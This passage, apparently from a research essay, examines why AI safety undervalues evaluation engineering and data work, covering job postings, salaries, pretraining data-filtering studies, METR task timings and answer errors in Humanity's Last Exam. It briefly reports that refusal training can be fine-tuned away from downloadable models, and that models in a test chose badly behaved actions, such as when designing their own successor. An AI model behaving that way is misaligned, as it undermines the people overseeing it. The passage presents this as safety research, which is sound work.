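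Experienced people disputed the last part. One hiring manager would generally choose a safety researcher over a business graduate for a management post, because a researcher can learn to manage but a manager without technical knowledge can't easily learn to set research priorities. A former civil servant had reached the same conclusion. The hiring manager also set a low bar for commitment, and had hired at least four people who seemed less committed than either hypothetical candidate. But the manager conceded that a reader who didn't understand what made these applicants stand out might have rejected two or three of them. Recruiters know what excellence at MATS looks like but may not recognise it elsewhere.

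The argument is mainly about managers, policy specialists and communicators. It applies less well to engineers, who have the technical knowledge that these hiring managers wanted and can compete for research fellowships. MATS uses timed programming tests to assess technical ability. The point about recognition still applies to engineers, though. A fellowship lasts a few months and usually produces a research project, so someone whose talent is keeping a dataset accurate for years has little chance to show it. Data specialists who don't program well would probably struggle to get in.

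Ryan Kidd of MATS similarly complains in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field seems to reward "technical prestige over building infrastructure". He uses "infrastructure" to mean organisations and training programmes, not test software, so the essay is not direct evidence about evaluation engineers. Kidd admits that many of his claims lack support and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.

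In the discussion that followed, Kidd said that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd added that more and more mentors care mainly about a fellow's ability to carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. This makes sense because mentors are choosing people to work on their own projects, but those projects may not involve any upkeep.

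*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, an evidence review from April 2026, estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships that year. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Those assessing applications had so little time for each one that good candidates could be rejected more or less by chance.

The review also argues that AI safety rewards researchers more than people who lead organisations, the reverse of most other fields, but its evidence is mainly anecdotal. It identifies shortages of senior researchers, research managers, operations staff and grantmakers. It has no section on evaluation engineers or data specialists, and doesn't list them among the subjects that need more information. Employers may have no trouble finding them, or nobody may have asked whether they do.

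### Counting the vacancies

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, runs a job board for work it thinks could reduce serious risks from AI. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), by the same author as the April review, counts the skills the board listed for each post between March 2023 and March 2026. A post could have several skills listed.

Research appeared in 43% of the posts, policy in 24.4% and software engineering in 20.7%. Data appeared in 2.3%, or 83 posts in three years.

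| Employer | Posts | Research | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 645 | 37.1% | 39.2% |
| AISI | 215 | 54.4% | 33.0% |
| Other public institutions | 171 | 40.4% | 11.7% |
| Universities | 229 | 85.6% | 10–20% |
| Nonprofits | 440 | 46.6% | 10–21% |

For universities and nonprofits, the post gives only the shares of the three most common skills and the share that combined software engineering with research, so the table shows the range of possible values.

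These figures fit the idea that neglect depends on the employer. AI companies asked for software engineering slightly more often than for research, and AISI asked for it in a third of its posts. Universities, where researchers depend most on papers, rarely did. But software engineering covers much more than evaluation, and about half of the companies' software posts also involved information security.

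The low figure for data is harder to interpret. The analysis concludes that the field probably doesn't need to attract data specialists. That would follow if employers already knew how much data work they needed, but critics say they don't. An employer who undervalues data work will advertise few data jobs. Employers may also buy the work from contractors or expect researchers to do it, and the board wouldn't list a data job in either case.

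The job board also reflects the judgement of the people who run it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), average monthly listings rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, perhaps partly because the board's staff got better at finding them. Demand for policy skills seemed to increase around when 80,000 Hours moved AI governance to the top of its career rankings. If the staff thought more highly of data work, they might well find more data jobs to list.

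Companies' own vacancy pages avoid this filter. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined them in early March 2026 for *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* Research made up 12% of open posts at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. xAI had 27 openings for work on human data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no posts dedicated to labelling, because companies tend to outsource that work or make the hiring less visible.

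Denain and Hutcheson also found several Anthropic roles for building simulated environments in which models practise new skills. This work takes much the same engineering as evaluating agents, since both need realistic tasks and reliable scoring. Safety teams may therefore be competing for engineers with teams that make models more capable, which could cause a shortage of evaluation engineers even if everyone respected evaluation work.

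In 2026 the operator of a job tracker reported explosive growth in hiring for evaluations and red-teaming. The report gave no counts, and the operator stood to gain if job-seekers believed they needed help finding such jobs. The operator also had trouble classifying jobs in evaluation infrastructure and human-feedback systems, so a count of jobs labelled "AI safety" could easily miss both.

### What evaluation engineers do, and what they earn

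In its advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations*, Anthropic asks for engineers to design tests, run hundreds of them reliably during training, and work out within hours whether a strange result comes from the model or the software. One sample project is to "take a flaky distributed eval pipeline and make it boring". Anthropic requires experience with systems that have to be reliable, and considers experience in curating large datasets an advantage. It doesn't mention publications among the qualifications.

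This is close to the maintenance work that conferences fail to reward, and here it is central to a well-paid job. But the tests cover everything Claude can do, and Anthropic would need most of them to build a good product even if it had no interest in safety.

Other advertisements concern safety more directly. *Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals*, also for Anthropic, is a role building datasets of realistic misuse, such as cyberattacks and influence operations. It calls for at least six years of software industry experience, which rules out most recent graduates. The AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* describes work on Inspect and on systems for running evaluations at scale.

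If companies thought less of evaluation engineering than of research, they might pay less for it. Anthropic's advertised salaries give no consistent answer.

| Anthropic post | Seen in 2026 | Advertised salary |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation engineer | June | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Evaluation engineer, on a job site | July | $500,000–$850,000 |
| Interpretability scientist | January | $315,000–$560,000 |
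| Interpretability scientist, on a job site | June | $350,000–$850,000 |
| Interpretability engineer, on a job site | June | $315,000–$560,000 |

Anthropic's job advertisements don't establish a pay gap in either direction between interpretability scientists and evaluation engineers. The ranges advertised in June suggested that interpretability scientists could earn far more, but a July copy of *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* listed a minimum of $500,000, above the maximum in the June version. The range for *Research Scientist, Interpretability* also varied, with a lower maximum on Anthropic's own page in January than in the job-site copy from June. Each range may cover several levels of seniority, and job sites can make mistakes.

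Unlike evaluation engineers, interpretability scientists need a strong record of scientific research. But even within interpretability, the job post *Research Engineer, Interpretability* describes engineering and infrastructure as "a bottleneck". Another Anthropic post offered $500,000 to $850,000 and listed experience in evaluation, building training environments and publishing influential work as possible advantages.

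Few data jobs have public salaries. Anthropic's *Data Engineer, Safeguards* role offered £170,000 to £220,000 in London for building the data systems that help the company detect misuse. Its *Data Operations Manager, Computer Use & Tool Use* role involves planning data collection with researchers and dealing with outside suppliers. Both jobs are very different from labelling data for a contractor, so a company can treat data work as skilled and important while the people who label the data remain badly paid.

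In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offered the same salary range, £85,000 to £135,000, in *Research Scientist, AISI* and *Research Engineer, AISI*. Candidates for a post on its model transparency team, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, use a single application form and state which role they lean towards. Applicants for either role need a record of good work, which can consist of publications, blog posts or other public contributions. For engineers, contributions to open-source software are a further advantage.

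Other employers also say they value many kinds of public work. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that the 38 leaders of AI safety organisations surveyed strongly encouraged applicants to share projects, tools and writing. They wanted proof that applicants could do the work and would take initiative. The list of people they found hardest to hire included chiefs of staff, policy specialists and Mandarin speakers, but not evaluation engineers or data specialists.

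Repairs to an open-source benchmark should satisfy such an employer, since anyone can see who made them. But a newcomer may find it hard to build a record this way. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, for example, accept code only from people they have already approved.

### Are researchers and engineers still different people?

The critics assume that prestigious researchers and less prestigious engineers do different jobs. Piskala (2026) argues in *The AI Roles Continuum* that large models have made this division much less clear. Researchers now have to write code that runs on many machines, and engineers often contribute ideas and appear as authors.

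Anthropic gives researchers and engineers the same title, "Member of Technical Staff", and says that engineers are authors on all its papers and are often listed first. If that is typical, an engineer there can get authorship credit that a university programmer might never receive.

Piskala relies mostly on job advertisements and companies' descriptions of themselves, which show how companies want applicants to see them. A survey of engineers might give a different impression. Piskala also acknowledges that scientists may still have higher rank or pay than engineers who do similar work. Anthropic still advertises separate posts for research scientists and research engineers, even though they share a title after joining.

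Merging the roles helps most with engineering that makes a new experiment possible, because the engineer can be an author on the resulting paper. An engineer who spends the year keeping old evaluations running may have no paper to join. A shared title may even hide this difference, because outsiders can't tell which members of technical staff do the maintenance. The merger also doesn't help contract labellers, who are seldom on the staff.

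### How coding agents change the demand

Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Senior engineers got much more out of the agents than junior engineers, because they noticed badly designed code and told the agents how to improve it. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the agents produced, and someone later had to rewrite it.

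In interviews, employers said they expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and to place more value on judgement and the ability to direct agents. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the change may come sooner. AISI already requires scientists and engineers on its model transparency team to supervise agents and check the agents' work.

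AI agents could help with upkeep. They can easily update a package or repair a file path, and many of the safety benchmarks that Chu and colleagues tested failed to run because of faults like these. If an agent can do the work in an afternoon, it matters less that nobody gets credit for it.

Judging whether a score means what it appears to mean is harder to delegate to agents. The scoring fault in CVE-Bench, for example, produced no error message, so someone had to doubt a believable result and check it. An agent may be able to do this too, but a person still has to decide whether to trust its answer. A junior engineer who accepts agents' code uncritically may do the same with their test results.

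Agents could also make new ideas more prestigious. Most of the technical organisations in the 2025 study expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. If employers start to compete for people with original research programmes, fellows will have more reason to present themselves that way. Employers would also want senior engineers, but many of those engineers would have gained their experience in junior execution jobs.

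### Following the applicants

None of this evidence shows how employers treat two equally able applicants, one with a method paper and the other with a well-maintained benchmark. Hiring managers can say what they value without knowing how they would choose between the two. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but that figure doesn't distinguish between those who built evaluations and those who developed methods.

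Kidd has suggested a long-term study comparing the results of different training programmes. It would be more informative here if it also recorded what each fellow worked on, which jobs they applied for and which they got. More than 2,000 fellows finish in a year, which should be enough for a useful comparison. But fellows choose their projects, so those who choose evaluation may differ in ability or ambition from those who choose methods.

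Researchers could avoid that problem with an experiment in which hiring managers rate invented CVs that are identical except for one item, such as a new training method, a new benchmark or two years of maintaining an old one. This would be cheap to run and would show how much hiring managers value each item on a CV. It would miss the personal references that employers trust most, but researchers could add references from an invented mentor who praises either a candidate's original ideas or their careful repairs.

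## Cases in which the work was done, and other explanations for neglect

Some teams have completed large data and evaluation projects in AI safety, regardless of how the field rewards such work. Their records show who funded the projects, how the people involved were rewarded and whether anyone maintained the results. This helps to separate low prestige from other explanations for neglect, such as cost. But because all these projects were carried out, they are better evidence of what makes such work possible than of what prevents it.

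### Filtering what a model learns

A language model learns from hundreds of millions of documents, and a few of them explain things its developers don't want it to know, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Developers usually deal with this afterwards by training the model to refuse. But the knowledge stays in the model, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away. Filtering instead removes the documents before training starts.

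*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way of doing this. (Kyle O'Brien is not the O'Brien of the expert survey.) The team had a language model list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. A program then searched every training document for those terms and kept the roughly 92% that contained too few to be flagged. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could judge the rest. For most of the training data, the team skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, preferring to lose some harmless biology rather than miss something dangerous.

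They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with earlier safeguards. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

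Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the team removed those above a threshold. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the model's 8.7 points above chance, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reported. The drop is well outside the margin of error, but the model had little knowledge of the subject even without filtering.

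The experiment also lacked labelled documents for testing its classifiers, so the team had Claude write harmful and harmless examples. The classifier that did best on these examples used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the team added this classifier to the filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages may differ too much from the examples Claude wrote. A good set of labelled web pages might have exposed the problem before anyone trained a model.

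Filtering can also backfire. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of web text. They then trained each model a little further on mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
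| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents, plus rewritten versions of less safe ones | 33.6% |
| All of these, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| All of these, plus lessons on why some requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags to unsafe passages during training brought the rate down further, to 8.4%. Deleting documents made the model less safe, and most of the improvement came from writing new ones.

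O'Brien and Casper's team suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrow behaviours.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a tendency directly by asking models to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in thousands of imagined situations, such as designing their own successor. An ordinary model chose the badly behaved action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from its training data lowered this to 31%. Keeping that text and adding made-up documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%.

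Many of those documents described situations like the ones in the test, but the improvement was just as large on a second set of questions with no matching documents. It also persisted after the usual later training. However, the models were small, and choosing between two written answers is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Why filtering research came late

O'Brien called the idea behind *Deep Ignorance* "intuitive yet understudied". If researchers get little credit for simple ideas, that might well explain why they neglected this one, but cost is another possible reason.

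Training one of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. If renting the chip costs $2 to $3 an hour, that comes to $40,000 to $60,000 per model. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a doctoral student could not. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI and had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, also told Fortune that such work is rare in public research because it is expensive and slow (Goldman, 2025, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*).

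How both teams got their computing power supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues developed their filters on chips donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, and ran their attacks on the finished models using a British public supercomputer. A fellowship paid part of O'Brien's costs. Tice's six-person team, three of whom were at Geodesic Research, used the same supercomputer and had help from two other donors. They avoided one full training run by reusing a model that O'Brien's team had released, but still could not afford to train each model several times to measure how much the results varied by chance.

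Filtering the data took much less compute than training the model. For *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier needed less than 1% of the calculations used in training a model. The whole filtering run, however, occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, about a seventh of the chip-hours that Tice and colleagues report for training a model of the same size. Testing whether the filter had worked took the most compute, because it required training a new model.

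Labels can cost more than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and documents they relied on had cost another team more than $200,000 to make. Cheaper chips would not reduce this cost, and at the rental prices above, the same money would pay for training at least three of their models.

Some researchers lack the equipment and skills as well as the money. In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) proposed training a model on filtered data, using that model to filter the data again, and repeating the process. The experiment would be cheap for such research, but Young, at the University of Cambridge, had neither the infrastructure nor the expertise to run it. This is clear evidence that lack of access can stop someone who wants to do data work and thinks it would be publishable.

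Some useful studies need only a few chips. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents. They used two chips for most of their models and eight for the largest. With filtering, the largest model did only as well at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute because they could not afford models large enough to test dangerous abilities. They described data filtering as "mostly neglected" apart from a few recent studies. Since small experiments like theirs were affordable, the cost of chips cannot explain all of that neglect.

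Low status doesn't explain the neglect well either. Maini and colleagues' paper appeared in the main conference track at NeurIPS, not the datasets track. ICLR accepted *Deep Ignorance* for 2026. Alec Radford was already famous as the lead author of the 2019 paper on GPT-2, an early language model. Researchers had also been filtering toxic text for years, so they did not consider filtering beneath them.

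A simpler explanation for the timing is that dangerous knowledge had only recently become a serious concern. In 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all warned that their models might already be able to help people make weapons, or might soon be. Open tools had also made the experiments easier. Tice and colleagues say they did not have to build a training system or collect web pages themselves because they could use software and datasets from EleutherAI, Hugging Face and others.

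Prestige may matter more for the people who supply the data. *Alignment Pretraining* used hundreds of thousands of stories from a group called Hyperstition and a labelled collection of safety writing from AISafety.info. Its acknowledgements thank both teams warmly, but the researchers who trained the models received the authorship, and neither team appears among the authors' affiliations.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that the companies with the most advanced models increasingly filter their training data, but that good labels are hard to get at that scale. The paper cites one filter that caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. Companies say little about how their filters work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, mentions removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to individual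 harms for later.

Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering training data to protect against chemical and biological weapons. It found that removing only directly relevant information had little effect, while removing enough to matter would probably make its models much less useful to scientists. It also expected models to increasingly look up information they had not learned in training. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind this decision, so outsiders can't judge how hard it tried. But it had the money, chips and staff, and it had already published an encouraging result. Concern for the models' usefulness explains the decision better than cost or prestige does.

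### Paying people to maintain evaluations

AISI pays engineers to build Inspect, its evaluation toolkit, which makes Inspect a good test of whether salaries can replace academic credit. Inspect Evals, the library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, has depended on a less secure arrangement. Jay, its head of technology and standards, said in an online discussion that AISI had contracted Arcadia Impact to maintain the library, that the developers were remote contractors, and that a restructuring had left future hiring uncertain.

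The arrangement produced a lot of work. The library began with dozens of evaluations, according to Allaire's announcement, and grew to more than 70 after eight months, more than 90 by September 2025, and over 200 now. The maintainers also brought contributed evaluations up to a common standard. Arcadia Impact argued that without the library, researchers would have to run unmaintained code from individual projects.

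Arcadia Impact made that argument in an appeal for donations. It said its staff worked on better tools and quality checks for evaluations when they had spare capacity. So even with a government contract, the maintainers were short of time and looking for money. Lack of time may also explain why they now accept code for the library only from approved contributors, since a small team may find it quicker to write fixes than to review strangers' code.

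The maintainers received a little academic credit for the work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, by Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, describes what they learned from eight months of maintaining the repository. They presented it as a poster at an ICML workshop, which generally counts for less than a paper at the main conference.

Short grants have paid for some of the work on Inspect. One independent developer spent a month adding features full-time, and another organisation built two of its software packages on the results. The developer then asked donors for another $10,000 to cover the next month while looking for long-term funding. A developer in this position may have to leave for lack of money, even if they care little about citations.

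AISI also tried paying bounties for finished work. From late 2024 it invited outsiders to propose and build new evaluations, with a final deadline in March 2025, and held online sessions to answer their questions. To support the programme, Arcadia Impact ran a weekend-style event in London, *AI Evaluations*, and 49 people signed up. The total prize pool was £3,400, about two weeks' pay at the bottom of AISI's salary range for engineers. Most participants must have come for reasons other than the money, such as meeting people in the field or the chance to have their tests used on new models before release.

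A bounty suits a new evaluation better than upkeep because the buyer can inspect the finished product, while nobody can specify repairs in advance. AISI could offer a reward for each repair, but people would then look for repairs that are easy to claim, which is a problem with any payment by measurable output.

### METR's tasks and the people who time them

METR also used a bounty to expand its tests of how well AI systems work without supervision. METR's *Bounty* asked for task ideas, detailed specifications and working, well-tested tasks. METR wanted each task to take a human professional more than two hours, and ideally some to take more than 20. The tasks were also meant to be easy to check for bugs and loopholes, so that a success would reflect real ability. The bounty thus tied payment to some of the quality checks that CVE-Bench and τ-bench lacked.

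METR needed to know how long people take to do each task, so its evaluations take much more work than a list of questions. *HCAST* (Rein et al., 2025) describes 189 tasks and 563 attempts at them by skilled people, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. That is most of a year's work for one full-time employee, not counting the time it took to build the tasks.

Someone who wrote one of those tasks later questioned the timings. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, METR allowed and even encouraged people to drop tasks when they were making no progress, generally stopped them after eight hours, and averaged only the successful attempts.

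Suppose four people would need three, five, ten and 14 hours to finish a task, an average of eight hours. If METR stopped everyone after eight hours, only the first two would finish, and the recorded average would be four hours. An AI system that completed the task would get credit for four hours of human work instead of eight, and so would look less capable than it is. The size of this error in METR's data is unclear, and the contributor revised the criticism substantially after METR's researchers replied.

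The same contributor had planned more tasks but stopped after the first, mainly because they mistakenly believed that METR would use only estimated times, some of them from people with a stake in making the numbers large. Money was available and the contributor was willing, but they doubted the quality of the measurement. Neither the prestige explanation nor the cost explanation includes that motive.

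### Prizes and authorship for exam questions

Unlike the two bounties, Humanity's Last Exam offered contributors academic credit as well as money. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI wanted a test of academic knowledge that the best models of the time would fail. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. People whose questions were accepted could become co-authors of the paper.

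The offer attracted a great many people. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reports nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. The final exam has 2,500 questions. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2026, so some contributors received authorship credit in a leading journal for writing one or two questions.

The answers were less impressive. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research. Its AI research tool did most of the checking, and human experts reviewed a sample. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers conflicted with the literature, give or take about four percentage points. The exam's organisers then arranged their own review of chemistry, biology and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Experts can disagree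 about a correct answer, so neither figure is exactly an error rate. But even 18% is a lot for a test that developers use to compare models whose scores are a few points apart.

The selection process probably made the problem worse. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only questions that the models got wrong went on to human reviewers. A question with a wrong official answer passes this check easily, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

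Suppose a test keeps only the questions that models get wrong. Of 100 submitted questions, 10 have wrong official answers, and models can answer 80% of the other 90. The test keeps all 10 faulty questions and 18 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 10% to 36% without anyone being careless. These numbers are invented, but the effect will occur in any test built this way, including tests of dangerous abilities.

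Human reviewers could have caught many of these errors, but checking a specialist's answer can take hours. FutureHouse pointed out that the instructions excused reviewers from fully verifying an answer if this would take more than five minutes. The biggest prizes went to people who wrote questions. In effect, the organisers spent money on getting hard questions and gave much less attention to checking them.

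The first release had about 3,000 questions. The organisers then invited the public to report errors, removed faulty questions and settled on 2,500. They later announced a version that they would continue to revise. The exam's fame probably helped, since FutureHouse could expect people to notice an audit of it. An obscure safety benchmark with the same share of wrong answers might never be audited.

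### Comparing prestige with its rivals

The cases contain some evidence for each explanation, and some against.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low prestige | Those who supplied stories and labels for *Alignment Pretraining* got thanks instead of authorship. | Leading conferences accepted papers on filtering. |
| Cost of computing power | Nonprofit teams needed donated or public chips to train their models. | Rathi and Radford needed at most eight chips. |
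| Lack of access | Young could propose an experiment but not run it. | Open tools and released models let Tice and colleagues run theirs. |
| Secrecy | Developers who filter their data seldom explain how, so others cannot build on it. | Anthropic published its experiment in some detail. |
| Commercial demand | Anthropic was unwilling to make its models much less useful to scientists. | AISI built Inspect without needing to sell it. |
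| Funders' priorities | The maintainers of Inspect Evals had to appeal for donations. | A $500,000 prize fund did not prevent wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. |

Cost and access best explain the neglect of filtering. Teams did the work soon after they got chips and open tools. Conferences rewarded them for it, but the rewards were for experiments with a clear result, not for the careful use of a known filter. Commercial demand matters more once a company has to decide whether to use a filter in its products.

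The evidence suggests that upkeep was neglected for lack of funding. AISI and Arcadia Impact found people to maintain evaluations for pay, even though the work offered very little academic credit. None of the records mentions a post that went unfilled for lack of interest. The maintainers lacked a steady income, which a paper in a better venue would not have provided.

Funding partly depends on prestige, though. A donor who finds new benchmarks more exciting than repairs may fund the benchmarks, in which case the low prestige of repairs causes the shortage of money. Funders' records could help settle this, because they would show how often maintainers apply and succeed compared with people proposing something new. If maintainers rarely apply, the problem arises before funders make a decision, because people never considered the work or could not afford to wait for an answer.

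Humanity's Last Exam is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that more credit would solve the problem. Contributors could earn money and authorship, yet many of their answers were doubtful. Offering similar rewards for finding and correcting errors would be a fairer test of whether credit can improve quality. The organisers took a step in that direction by asking for error reports, but only after the exam was in use.
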